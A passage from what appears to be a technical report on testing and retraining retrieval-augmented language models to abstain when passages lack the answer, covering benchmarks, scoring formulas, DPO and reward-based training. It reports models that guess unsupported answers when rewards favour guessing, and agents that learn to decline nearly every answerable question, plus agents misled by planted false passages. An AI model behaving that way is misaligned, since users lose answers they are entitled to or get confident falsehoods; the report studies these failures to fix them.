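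These rates are far higher than Setiawan's 1%, even for models of similar size. Qwen3-8B answered 61.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, while Setiawan's Qwen2.5-7B answered none of those with missing evidence. The partial evidence may be one reason, because a passage that names the right director makes the question look answerable. Setiawan's output format may be another, because it included a field where the model had to choose "answer" or "abstain" every time. The questions and model versions also differ, so we can't tell from these two studies which reason matters more.

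### Removing accidental clues

The way a tester builds noise can give away which contexts are insufficient. Chen and colleagues looked for such clues by pairing a sufficient context with an insufficient one and checking how often a simple rule picked the sufficient one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, a simple rule chose between two questions by counting how many of each question's words appeared in the passage. It picked the question the passage could answer 99.3% of the time when the other question was unrelated, but only 57.3% of the time when the other was an unanswerable question that someone had written about that passage. On IIRC, a set of questions that need information from several articles, a rule that used only the number of passages picked correctly 89.1% of the time.

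Even when two sets have the same number of passages, other clues can reveal which one lacks a needed passage. When Chen and colleagues replaced a needed HotpotQA passage with a distractor, a rule based on the question's important words correctly distinguished the original set from the altered one 94.1% of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets lowered this to 51.0%, but a classifier that read the passages without the question still succeeded 74.3% of the time.

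These clues matter most when a model has learned to abstain by training on examples built the same way as the test. It may have learned to say "I don't know" whenever the context is short or shares few words with the question, and so do well on the test but badly on real searches. Before running the model, a tester can check how well such simple rules score on the test. The tester can also include some all-noise contexts taken directly from the real search system.

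### Fixing the instruction and judging the replies

The test should use the same instruction as the system that users will get. Setiawan took a prompt that told models to use only the context and added a rule to abstain if the context was insufficient. On average, the share of misleading contexts that the models answered fell from 58.2% to 41.6%. But when every passage was golden, the share they answered also fell, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions with golden passages, 45.8% had been correct.

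Sorting the replies is hard because models decline in many ways. Sun and colleagues trained their own model to decline with a fixed sentence, which is easy to detect. Zhou and colleagues combined a language model's judgement with searches for the exact answer and for words that signal declining. The tester has to decide in advance whether a reply such as "I'm not certain, but it may be Delhi" counts as an answer, since a judge could reasonably classify it either way.

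*AbstentionBench* uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to judge whether a reply abstains, and this judge was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. If it were wrong equally often on answers and abstentions, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain on about 12% of questions. ChatQA's abstention rate of 10.2% on "neither" questions would be hard to distinguish from zero with such a judge.

It is also safer to use a judge other than the model under test. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), several models checked test questions that they and other models had written. On one of the two question sets, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of the others'. Claude-4-Sonnet, however, judged its own questions more harshly.

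### What each score measures

Sun and colleagues score the replies with these fractions, where "inside the boundary" means that the answer is in the model's memory, the passages or both:

- Accuracy = (correct answers inside the boundary + abstentions on neither questions) ÷ all questions
- Recall = correct answers inside the boundary ÷ questions inside the boundary
- Precision = correct answers inside the boundary ÷ all replies that give an answer
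- Abstention recall = abstentions on neither questions ÷ neither questions
- Abstention precision = abstentions on neither questions ÷ all abstentions

A lucky guess on a "neither" question gets no credit and lowers precision. F1, a common way to combine precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The same formula combines the two abstention scores.

Abstention recall means little on its own, since a model that declined every question would score 100%. Abstention precision falls when a model declines answerable questions, but it also depends on how many "neither" questions the test contains, so the tester should also report how many answerable questions the model declined.

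### RAAT on 3,000 questions

RAAT's results show how these scores are related. Sun and colleagues tested it on 3,000 questions and report an accuracy of 46.2% and a recall of 70.2%. RAAT never abstained, so its accuracy counts only correct answers, and it gave 0.462 × 3,000 = 1,386 of them. These were 70.2% of the questions inside the boundary, so about 1,386 ÷ 0.702 = 1,974 questions were inside it. The other 1,026 or so were "neither" questions.

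The remaining 1,614 replies all count as wrong. Of these, 588 were on questions that RAAT could have answered and 1,026 were on questions where it should have abstained.

A model that always answers can score at most 1,974 ÷ 3,000 = 65.8% on this test, because even if it gets all 1,974 questions inside the boundary right, it fails the other 1,026. Better reading or a better memory could have fixed at most 588 of RAAT's errors.

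Comparing RAAT with a hypothetical cautious model shows how other ways of scoring hide this. Inside the boundary, the cautious model gives 1,286 correct answers (100 fewer than RAAT), 538 wrong answers and 150 needless abstentions. It abstains on 600 of the 1,026 "neither" questions and answers the other 426.

| Score | RAAT | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of the 1,974 answerable questions | 70.2% | 65.1% |
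| Correct answers, as a share of all 3,000 questions | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy, with credit for proper abstentions | 46.2% | 62.9% |
| Precision | 46.2% | 57.2% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 58.5% |
| Abstention precision | None to score | 80.0% |
| Number of wrong answers | 1,614 | 964 |

The first row gives the scores on a test without "neither" questions. RAAT wins by five points, and the 1,026 unsupported answers don't appear because the test omits the questions that produce them. The second row includes the "neither" questions but counts an abstention as an error. RAAT wins again, so this score creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. The cautious model leads only when the score rewards proper abstentions or penalizes wrong answers.

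The comparison between RAAT and its starting model has the same weakness. RAAT raised the share of correct answers from 42.2% to 46.2%, but neither model abstained on any of the 1,026 questions.

Accuracy also depends on the mixture of questions. If "neither" questions made up 10% of the test instead of 34%, RAAT would score about 0.9 × 70.2% = 63.2% without behaving any differently. Sun and colleagues kept the mixture their search produced. A tester who adds questions to the smaller cases can score each case separately, then weight each score by how often its case occurs in real use.

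An observed abstention rate of zero is stronger evidence when the test has more "neither" questions. With no abstentions in 1,026 questions, the true abstention rate is very probably below 0.3%, but with none in 20, it could still be as high as 14%.

### What the public tests contain

Several public benchmarks include questions that a model should decline to answer, but they differ in why those questions have no answer and in what the model has to do.

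RGB, a 2024 benchmark, comes closest to the setting this report covers. According to Setiawan, it mixes golden passages with on-topic distractors in different proportions, and it includes one part where no passage has the answer and another where passages contain false statements. Zhou and colleagues used RGB's English and Chinese questions but built their own distractors.

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, a dataset covering 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article, then judged the relevance of up to ten passages retrieved for each question. For about 25,000 questions, none of the passages was relevant. For example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for returned the article on calculators, which doesn't explain it.

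NoMIRACL prompts the model to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", rather than to answer the question. The scores measure whether a model recognises useless passages, so a model could score well and still answer when a user asks the question directly. Llama-2 and Orca-2 models wrongly reported an answer in over 88% of the sets where every passage was noise. Mistral and Llama-3 models did so less often, but missed the answer in up to 74.9% of the sets that had one.

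Muhamed and colleagues started from answerable questions with passages and had language models damage them in 176 ways. The damage falls into six categories, such as a missing fact, two contradictory revenue figures or a question about a company division that doesn't exist. Some changes are mild enough that the model being tested should still answer. An expert checked 180 items from each of the two resulting sets and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

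A model scores on a damaged question only if it declines and gives the code for the right reason, so the headline scores are lower than plain abstention rates would be. The best scores were 73.0% with single documents (Claude-4-Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have declined, but it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time and declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

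*AbstentionBench* is the broadest of these tests, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Most of them have nothing to do with retrieval. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Models abstained on almost none of the questions in one medical dataset, but on nearly all of those in a set about things nobody knows. The 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 abstained at almost the same rate.

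| Test | Why the model should decline | What it has to do | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Every passage is noise | Decline the question | Untuned Qwen-2.5-7B declined 36.3% with Zhou and colleagues' distractors |
| NoMIRACL | Every passage is noise | Report that no answer is present | Llama-2 and Orca-2 failed on over 88% |
| RefusalBench | The question or passages have one of six defects | Decline and name the defect | Best scores 73.0% and 47.4% |
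| AbstentionBench | Mostly defects in the question itself | Decline, express doubt or point out the problem | From near 0% to near 100%, depending on the dataset |

A newer benchmark, *HopRefusalBench* (2026), tests systems that search several times before answering. Each of its 889 questions requires a chain of steps, one of which can't be completed. The broken step may be at the beginning, middle or end. A break at the beginning is easy to miss because the later steps still look reasonable. A model can pass by declining, asking for clarification or qualifying its answer so that it doesn't rely on the broken step.

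The scores in the table are for models released up to about mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to how the newest models would do. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Luna only to judge whether evidence was sufficient. It ranked the better context higher in 78.4% of pairs, counting ties as half. *DeclineCraft* tests newer open models, such as Gemma 4 31B, by having them answer Minecraft questions directly.

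The four benchmarks in the table also give each question the same label for every model, regardless of what that model remembers. Their all-noise questions therefore mix the "memory-only" and "neither" cases. That is enough to test a system that must answer only from its passages. If a system may also use memory, its developer has to sort the questions by what that model remembers.

### Errors that spoil a test

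The most direct error is a distractor that contains the answer. The model reads it correctly, answers, and loses points for not abstaining. Removing passages that contain the answer's exact words, as Setiawan did, leaves those that only imply it. Two passages can also give the answer together, as when one names the director of *Parasite* and the other gives his year of birth, so the checker should read the whole set of passages at once. It also helps to read every correct answer the model gives to a neither question, since each one is a guess, a half-remembered fact or a sign of a bad label.

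Labels can also go out of date when the model changes. Sun and colleagues tested the untuned model to determine which answers were in memory, then used those labels to score the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning taught a model some of the answers, as RAFT is meant to do, giving those newly learned answers would count as failing to abstain. Sorting the questions again with the fine-tuned model fixes this but hides any facts the model has forgotten, because those questions drop out of the memory-only case. Sorting the questions with both versions shows which facts the model gained and which it lost.

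The labels also need to change when the passages change. Zhou and colleagues added a golden passage to nine distractors but kept labels based on memory alone, so a model could get credit for abstaining on a question whose answer was in the passages. Their noise-only version had the best abstention score in that condition, and they warn readers to interpret such scores with caution.

Instructing a model not to use its memory can hide what it knows. Without passages, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 32.7% of the Natural Questions items in Setiawan's comparison. Given on-topic noise and told to abstain if the context was insufficient, it answered none of them. A permissive scorer would count this as over-abstention on about a third of the questions.

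The reverse happened with the misleading passages. In 4.3% of the answers given to these, the models ignored the false statement and answered correctly, but Setiawan counted the answers as failures because the passages didn't support them. For a system that may use its memory, these are some of the best replies in the test. The instruction and the scoring therefore have to follow the same rule on using memory, and a tester interested in both rules has to run the test twice.

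## How to retrain a model so that it can decline

A model that always answers can learn to abstain if its training gives some credit for abstaining. The hard part is teaching it to decline only when it should. Developers can change the target replies, train on pairs of better and worse replies, or use reinforcement learning with a reward that scores abstentions differently from wrong answers.

### Adding "I don't know" targets

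The simplest repair is to replace some of the answers in the training set with "I don't know". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, did this for a contest on the CRAG question set. They kept the original answers to comparison questions, false-premise questions and questions answered with yes, no, true or false, and replaced all the others. The contest gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0. Their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 0.096 in the online test. An untuned Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages scored −0.32 on a sample of finance questions.

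These targets did not depend on what the model knew, so it learned to decline by type of question, including some questions that were answerable. When the team let an untuned model with retrieval try film questions first, correct answers rose by 2.6 points and wrong ones by 1.3.

Sun and colleagues matched the training targets to the model's knowledge, using "I don't know" only for "neither" questions. Plain fine-tuning on these targets made RAAT abstain on 80.7% of "neither" questions, up from zero, but it correctly answered only 37.4% of the questions inside its boundary, down from 70.2%. A version that also learned to classify questions by knowledge case performed about the same, abstaining on 78.6% of "neither" questions and correctly answering 38.8% of those inside its boundary. On the 3,000 test questions, this version gave about 363 wrong answers, compared with the original RAAT's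 1,614, but it needlessly declined about 1,065 of the 1,974 questions inside its boundary.

The retrained model abstained on 62% of the test questions, although it should have abstained on only 34%. The share of abstentions in the training set, which Sun and colleagues kept at 70% while tuning their other settings, may explain much of this. The model did abstain more often on questions outside the boundary (78.6%) than on those inside it (54%), but the difference was modest.

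Plain fine-tuning made the model responsive to its prompt again. Putting three worked examples in the prompt had no effect on RAAT's abstention, but after plain fine-tuning, the same kind of prompt lowered abstention on "neither" questions from 80.7% to 53.1% and raised correct answers inside the boundary from 37.4% to 63.1%. Overall accuracy reached 59.7%, not far below the 64.1% of the more elaborate method that Sun and colleagues recommend.

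### Preferred and rejected replies in Divide-Then-Align

That method, Divide-Then-Align, starts from a model already fine-tuned on retrieved passages. It sorts the training questions into the four knowledge cases, then gives the model pairs of replies to each question, one preferred and one rejected.

| Where the answer is | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | The true answer | "I don't know" |
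| Memory only | The true answer | A wrong answer produced from the noise; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | The true answer | A wrong answer produced with the passages; a wrong answer produced without them; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | A wrong answer produced from the noise; a wrong answer produced without passages; the true answer |

The training uses a language model's own wrong answers as rejected replies, so it targets mistakes that the model makes. For example, if the model answers "Jakarta" when given only the passage about the Jakarta hotel, and "Mumbai" when given no passage, the training uses both answers as rejected replies.

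Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the model on these pairs. Sun and colleagues write its loss as:

L_DPO = −log σ(τ [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. With τ = 1, the formula simplifies to −log[p(preferred) / (p(preferred) + p(rejected))]. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 and "Jakarta" 0.40. The loss is then about 3.7. If training changes these to 0.60 and 0.05, it falls to about 0.08. (In DPO's usual form, each probability is divided by the one that a frozen copy of the starting model gives, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. Sun and colleagues' formula leaves this out.)

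Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two replies' probabilities, training can lower it without making the preferred reply likely. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.001 and "Jakarta" 0.00001, the loss is only about 0.01, but the model will almost certainly output something else, such as "Mumbai". Sun and colleagues found that DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected replies. They therefore added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply, which falls only when that reply becomes more probable.

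They also added a small classifier, which reads the model's hidden state at the last token and predicts which of the four cases the question belongs to. The full loss is:

L = L_DPO + 1.0 × L_fine-tuning + 0.5 × L_classification

Removing each part in turn gives the following results for Llama-2-7B:

| Version | Accuracy | Correct inside the boundary | Abstention on "neither" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
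| Full loss | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Without DPO | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% |
| Without the fine-tuning loss | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Without the classifier | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.4% |

The fine-tuning loss taught the model to abstain, and DPO stopped it from abstaining too often. The classifier added one point, which is too small a gain to rely on because Sun and colleagues ran each experiment only once. (These figures come from the paper's tables, because its text misstates how much accuracy falls without the fine-tuning loss.)

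Removing the wrong answers from the rejected replies reduced abstention on "neither" questions from 65.0% to 38.5%, while correct answers inside the boundary rose from 63.7% to 68.5%. The model still learned to say "I don't know", but it guessed more often because it had less training against its usual guesses.

The abstention share also needs tuning. Raising it from 10% to 70% improved the combined abstention score, but raising it further worsened it. Results were also worse with 10,000 pairs than with 5,000, which Sun and colleagues attribute to noise in the larger set. Training takes only about six hours of GPU time, but a developer must first sort the questions into the four cases.

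### Why reject even the true answer?

When neither the retrieved passages nor the model's earlier training supplies the answer, the true answer is one of the rejected replies. If an employee asks who won yesterday's vote for staff representative, and the search returns only the voting procedure, training lowers the probability of the winner's name along with the losers'. Sun and colleagues argue that accepting a correct answer without evidence may encourage speculation. The model can't distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones, so training that favours correct guesses favours guessing in general.

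The argument is weaker for facts that the model recalls unreliably, many of which count as unknown under Sun and colleagues' strict threshold. If the passages don't help either, the training teaches the model to withhold an answer that would usually be right. Labelling errors can do similar harm, because if GPT-4o misses an answer in the passages, the training penalises the model for giving it.

A developer could leave the true answer out of the rejected replies, so that the pairs rank "I don't know" only above wrong answers. The fine-tuning loss would still favour abstaining, but no pair would directly train the model against the true answer. Sun and colleagues did not test this, because their ablations removed wrong answers from the rejected replies but always kept the true one.

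### What the method gained and lost

Sun and colleagues applied Divide-Then-Align to all three of their fine-tuned models:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct inside the boundary | Abstention on "neither" questions | Denoise rate | Context utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT (Llama-2-7B) | 46.2% | 70.2% | 0% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| After Divide-Then-Align | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 68.9% | 52.8% |
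| Ret-Robust (Llama-2-13B) | 51.6% | 71.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 44.5% |
| After Divide-Then-Align | 64.8% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| ChatQA (Llama-3-8B) | 46.1% | 60.9% | 10.2% | 54.5% | 46.8% |
| After Divide-Then-Align | 65.5% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 48.9% |

Accuracy rose by 13 to 19 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method falls short on the denoise and context utilization rates, but only RAAT got worse on both. Ret-Robust's denoise rate fell by 13.2 points while its context utilization rate rose slightly, and ChatQA improved on both. Abstentions lower both rates, which explains some of the losses.

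For Llama-2-7B, the percentages convert to these approximate counts on the 3,000 test questions. The middle column is the version without DPO.

| Outcome | RAAT | Without DPO | Divide-Then-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,386 | 766 | 1,257 |
| Wrong answers inside the boundary | 588 | 143 | 303 |
| Wrong answers to "neither" questions | 1,026 | 220 | 359 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 1,065 | 414 |
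| Proper abstentions | 0 | 806 | 667 |

Divide-Then-Align cut RAAT's wrong answers from 1,614 to 662 and lost only 129 correct ones. The 414 needless abstentions did less harm than their number suggests, because RAAT was already getting many questions inside the knowledge boundary wrong.

The best version depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0. Divide-Then-Align beats RAAT if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.14. It gives 491 more correct answers and 299 more wrong ones than the version without DPO, so it beats that version only if the penalty is below about 1.6. If the penalty is above about 2.1, declining every question would beat all three. The retrained model still answered 35% of the "neither" questions.

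The ability to decline also transfers imperfectly. Sun and colleagues' model, trained on their three original question sets, abstained on 76.7% of "neither" questions when tested on HotpotQA. But by calculation from their scores, it also declined about 43% of the questions inside the boundary, compared with about 14% for a version trained on HotpotQA itself. The method also made a model less accurate on biomedical questions than on general ones.

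Sun and colleagues treated the altered passages in ConFiQA as noise, and their model reached 81.2% accuracy on the dataset, compared with 43.5% for RAAT. They take this as evidence that the model can resist false passages planted in a collection. However, they trained it on 4,500 examples from the same dataset, so it may have learned to recognise how the dataset's creators altered the text, which might not help if an attacker wrote false passages differently.

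### Deciding from the passages alone

Trust-Align (Song and colleagues, 2024) trains models to follow the strict rule of declining whenever the passages lack the answer. Sun and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B using only one source of knowledge to decide when the model should answer, though they used their own method rather than Trust-Align.

| Source used to choose the preferred reply | Accuracy | Correct inside the boundary | Abstention on "neither" questions | Context utilization |
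|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 52.8% |
| Passages alone | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 41.7% |
| Memory alone | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% | 23.1% |

These scores follow the permissive rule, which puts a model trained for the strict rule at a disadvantage, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. By calculation, the passages-alone version needlessly declined about 657 of the 3,000 questions, while only about 217 were answerable only from memory. Even if the strict rule counted an abstention on every one of those 217 as correct, about 440 needless abstentions would remain. The model's context utilization also fell, although its training always favoured answering when a golden passage was present. This fits the earlier result for Trust-Align 3B, which declined many questions whose source passage it had received.

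Choosing which questions a model should decline based only on what it knew beforehand is a worse mistake in a retrieval system. If the model didn't already know a company's parental leave policy, it learns to decline a question about it even when the retrieved passages include the right handbook page.

Finetune-RAG (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) addresses a related problem. It trains a model on a genuine document alongside a fabricated one, with an answer based on the genuine document as the target. This can teach the model to resist false passages, but because a genuine document is always present, the training includes no examples where the model should abstain.

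### Rewards for correct, wrong and declined answers

Fixed labels mark each question as "answer" or "decline" before training begins. With reinforcement learning, the decision can depend on how likely the model is to be right. The model writes several replies to each question, a scorer gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more probable.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average:

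p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

When c = 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so guessing is better than abstaining if there is any chance of being right. The formula sets only the incentive, and the model still has to learn to estimate how likely it is to be right.

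Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) set c to 1 and compared this three-outcome reward with a two-outcome one that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. They trained the models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with retrieved passages. Its last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

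| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-outcome reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-outcome reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-outcome reward produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. The three-outcome reward removed well over half of the remaining wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct ones by 7.8 points. That drop was larger on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where correct answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and wrong ones fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

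An example shows why the rewards have different effects. Suppose the model replies to a question four times, abstaining once and answering wrongly three times. Under the two-outcome reward, all four replies get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-outcome reward, the abstention gets 0 while the average is −0.75, so abstaining becomes more probable. If the model instead gives two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, and abstaining becomes less probable.

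Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. By the same algebra, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 25% if abstaining earns −0.5, and above 75% if it earns 0.5. Abstention on CRAG rose as predicted, from 15.4% with a reward of −0.5 to 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. They recommend 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness" score. That score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which weights the outcomes exactly as the recommended reward does, so it favours that setting. A developer who considers wrong answers worse than this weighting implies would have reason to choose a higher reward for abstaining.

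In another variant, they sampled 256 replies to each question before training, then gave a positive reward for abstaining on questions where none was correct. This lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that labels fixed before training become inaccurate as the model learns, which would also be a problem for Divide-Then-Align. Their tests don't sort questions into the four knowledge cases, so we can't tell how many of the abstentions were unnecessary.

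### Search agents trained with rewards

A search agent decides what to look up, whether to search again and when to answer. Developers commonly train such agents with a reward for correct final answers only, which corresponds to c = 0. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent trained from that model with such a reward. They told both to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions, the training raised correct answers from 41.25% to 51.25% but lowered abstention from 18.75% to 3.65%, so wrong answers also rose by about five percentage points.

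In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tracked the same loss of abstention during training. They deleted the passages that held the answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and checked whether the agent abstained. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

Rewarding agents for abstaining can make them abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. By the threshold calculation, this agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. The same training with no reward for abstaining produced an agent that answered 49.3% of questions correctly. The researchers explain that abstaining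 is much easier than a multi-step search, so the agent finds the reward for abstaining before it learns to search.

Yang and colleagues identify another possible cause in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that all of these studies use in some form. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight replies abstain and six are wrong. The average reward is −0.75c and the standard deviation is about 0.43c, so the adjusted rewards are:

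- for each abstention: 0.75c / 0.43c ≈ 1.73
- for each wrong answer: −0.25c / 0.43c ≈ −0.58

When no reply in the group is correct, the penalty c cancels out, so the push towards abstaining is equally strong whether c is 0.1 or 9. In tests with c = 0.1, where the agent should answer if its chance of being correct is above 9%, GRPO drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation fixed this, because it keeps a small penalty small. The same cancellation would turn a reward of 0.05 into a strong push, so it may have contributed to the 99.9% abstention rate, although Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this.

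Rewards for abstaining are safer if the agent is taught to search first. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on 5,000 example searches, it abstained on 23.9% of questions with a fixed reward of 0.2 and on 44.1% with a reward of 0.8. Correct answers fell from 55.2% with no reward for abstaining to 48.8% with the smaller reward and 42.6% with the larger one.

The AWA-RL method sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. It uses an agent that never abstains to estimate p, the chance of a correct answer, then gives a reward of 1 − p^γ for abstaining, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is about 0.37 on a question the agent gets right 10% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above about 25%. The method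 also lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely. Compared with the agent that had no reward for abstaining, the agent trained with AWA-RL gave about 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

BAPO instead controls when abstaining is rewarded. In the BAPO experiments, a bonus of 0.5 for abstaining held back the agent's progress, even when it was given only if every other reply in the group was wrong. BAPO therefore keeps the bonus off early in training unless abstention drops below 5%, and turns it on once the agent's score stops improving. Even then, it gives no bonus on questions where the agent's replies vary widely, because the agent may still be exploring.

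An agent that finds no answer should sometimes search again before declining. Yang and colleagues studied this by adding eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection while leaving the true evidence in place. The copies filled the top search results, and agents often stopped after one or two searches and repeated the claim. EchoSpec first trains the agent on example searches that continue past such copies, then uses reinforcement learning with c = 0.1. The agent gets the same bonus for finding the evidence whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't change the threshold for answering. Eight copies overturned 58.8% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, but only 28.9% after training. The trained agent still found the true evidence only 25.8% of the time and answered 16.7% of these questions correctly.

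### How the failures show in tests

Yang and colleagues tested whether missing evidence made agents abstain by running the same questions with the evidence in the collection and with it deleted. The untrained and conventionally trained models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted. The abstention rate of their EchoSpec agent based on Qwen2.5-7B rose little more, from 27.8% to 37.6%, while that of the version based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. Some abstentions with the evidence in place may be proper, since an agent can fail to find it, but the small differences suggest that most of the models were reacting to something other than missing evidence.

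Testing on a different kind of task can show whether a model has learned to decline anything unfamiliar. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untuned model solved 83.0% of the problems. The version fine-tuned with "I don't know" targets declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The version trained with the three-outcome reward declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

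Each way of retraining tends to leave a different pattern in the scores:

| Training | Likely failure | Sign in a test |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" targets | Declines broadly | Few correct answers inside the boundary, with high abstention on "neither" questions |
| Divide-Then-Align | Declines half-remembered facts and new kinds of question | More over-abstention on question sets it was not trained on |
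| Labels based on passages alone | Declines what it remembers | Low denoise rate, mostly from abstentions |
| Reward for correct answers only | Guesses | Abstention near zero in every knowledge case |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | Stops trying | Abstention near 100%, or accuracy that stops rising during training |

A good result in one test may also fail to carry over to another. The AWA-RL agent abstained on about 19% of questions in its developers' tests at the recommended setting. When Yang and colleagues ran the released version with its own prompt, it abstained on 0.0% of questions whose evidence they had deleted. Differences in the questions, the search limits or the way of counting abstentions might explain the gap, but neither study establishes the cause.

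## How to stop unsupported answers outside the model

Retraining requires access to a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues point out that later training can erode a model's learned tendency to abstain. A developer can instead add a check outside the model. The check can examine the passages before the model answers, measure the model's confidence in its answer, or compare the finished answer with the passages.

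### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

A passage can be relevant without answering the question. In the Oberoi example, the passage connecting the family to the Oberoi Group is relevant but doesn't name the city of the head office. Together with the passage that gives the head office as Delhi, it answers the question.

Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient context if they support a plausible answer to the question. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not add missing ones. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Incomplete or contradictory information counts as insufficient.

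The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions that have no reference answer. But a passage that falsely places the Oberoi Group's head office in Jakarta also counts as sufficient, so a sufficiency check offers little protection against outdated or planted facts.

Joren and colleagues compared several automatic raters, including TRUE-NLI, on their 115 hand-labelled cases. TRUE-NLI is an entailment model that estimates whether one text implies another.

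| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Share of sufficient contexts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions and one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 72.6% |
| Search for the answer's text | Yes | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The best rater was tested on only 115 cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. The cases were deliberately difficult, so its accuracy on ordinary questions may be higher. FLAMe can read only short inputs, so the researchers split the passages into 1,600-token chunks and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This saves money, but it can miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

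### Why blocking every insufficient context is too blunt

The simplest way to use a rater is to make the system abstain whenever the rater judges the context insufficient. Apart from the rater's mistakes, this is the right policy for a system that must answer only from its passages. But it discards many good answers if the system may also use memory, because the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. If 45 of every 100 contexts were insufficient, blocking them all would lose 16 to 28 correct answers.

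Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rater's verdict with the model's confidence, in a method they call selective generation. They obtain the confidence in one of two ways:

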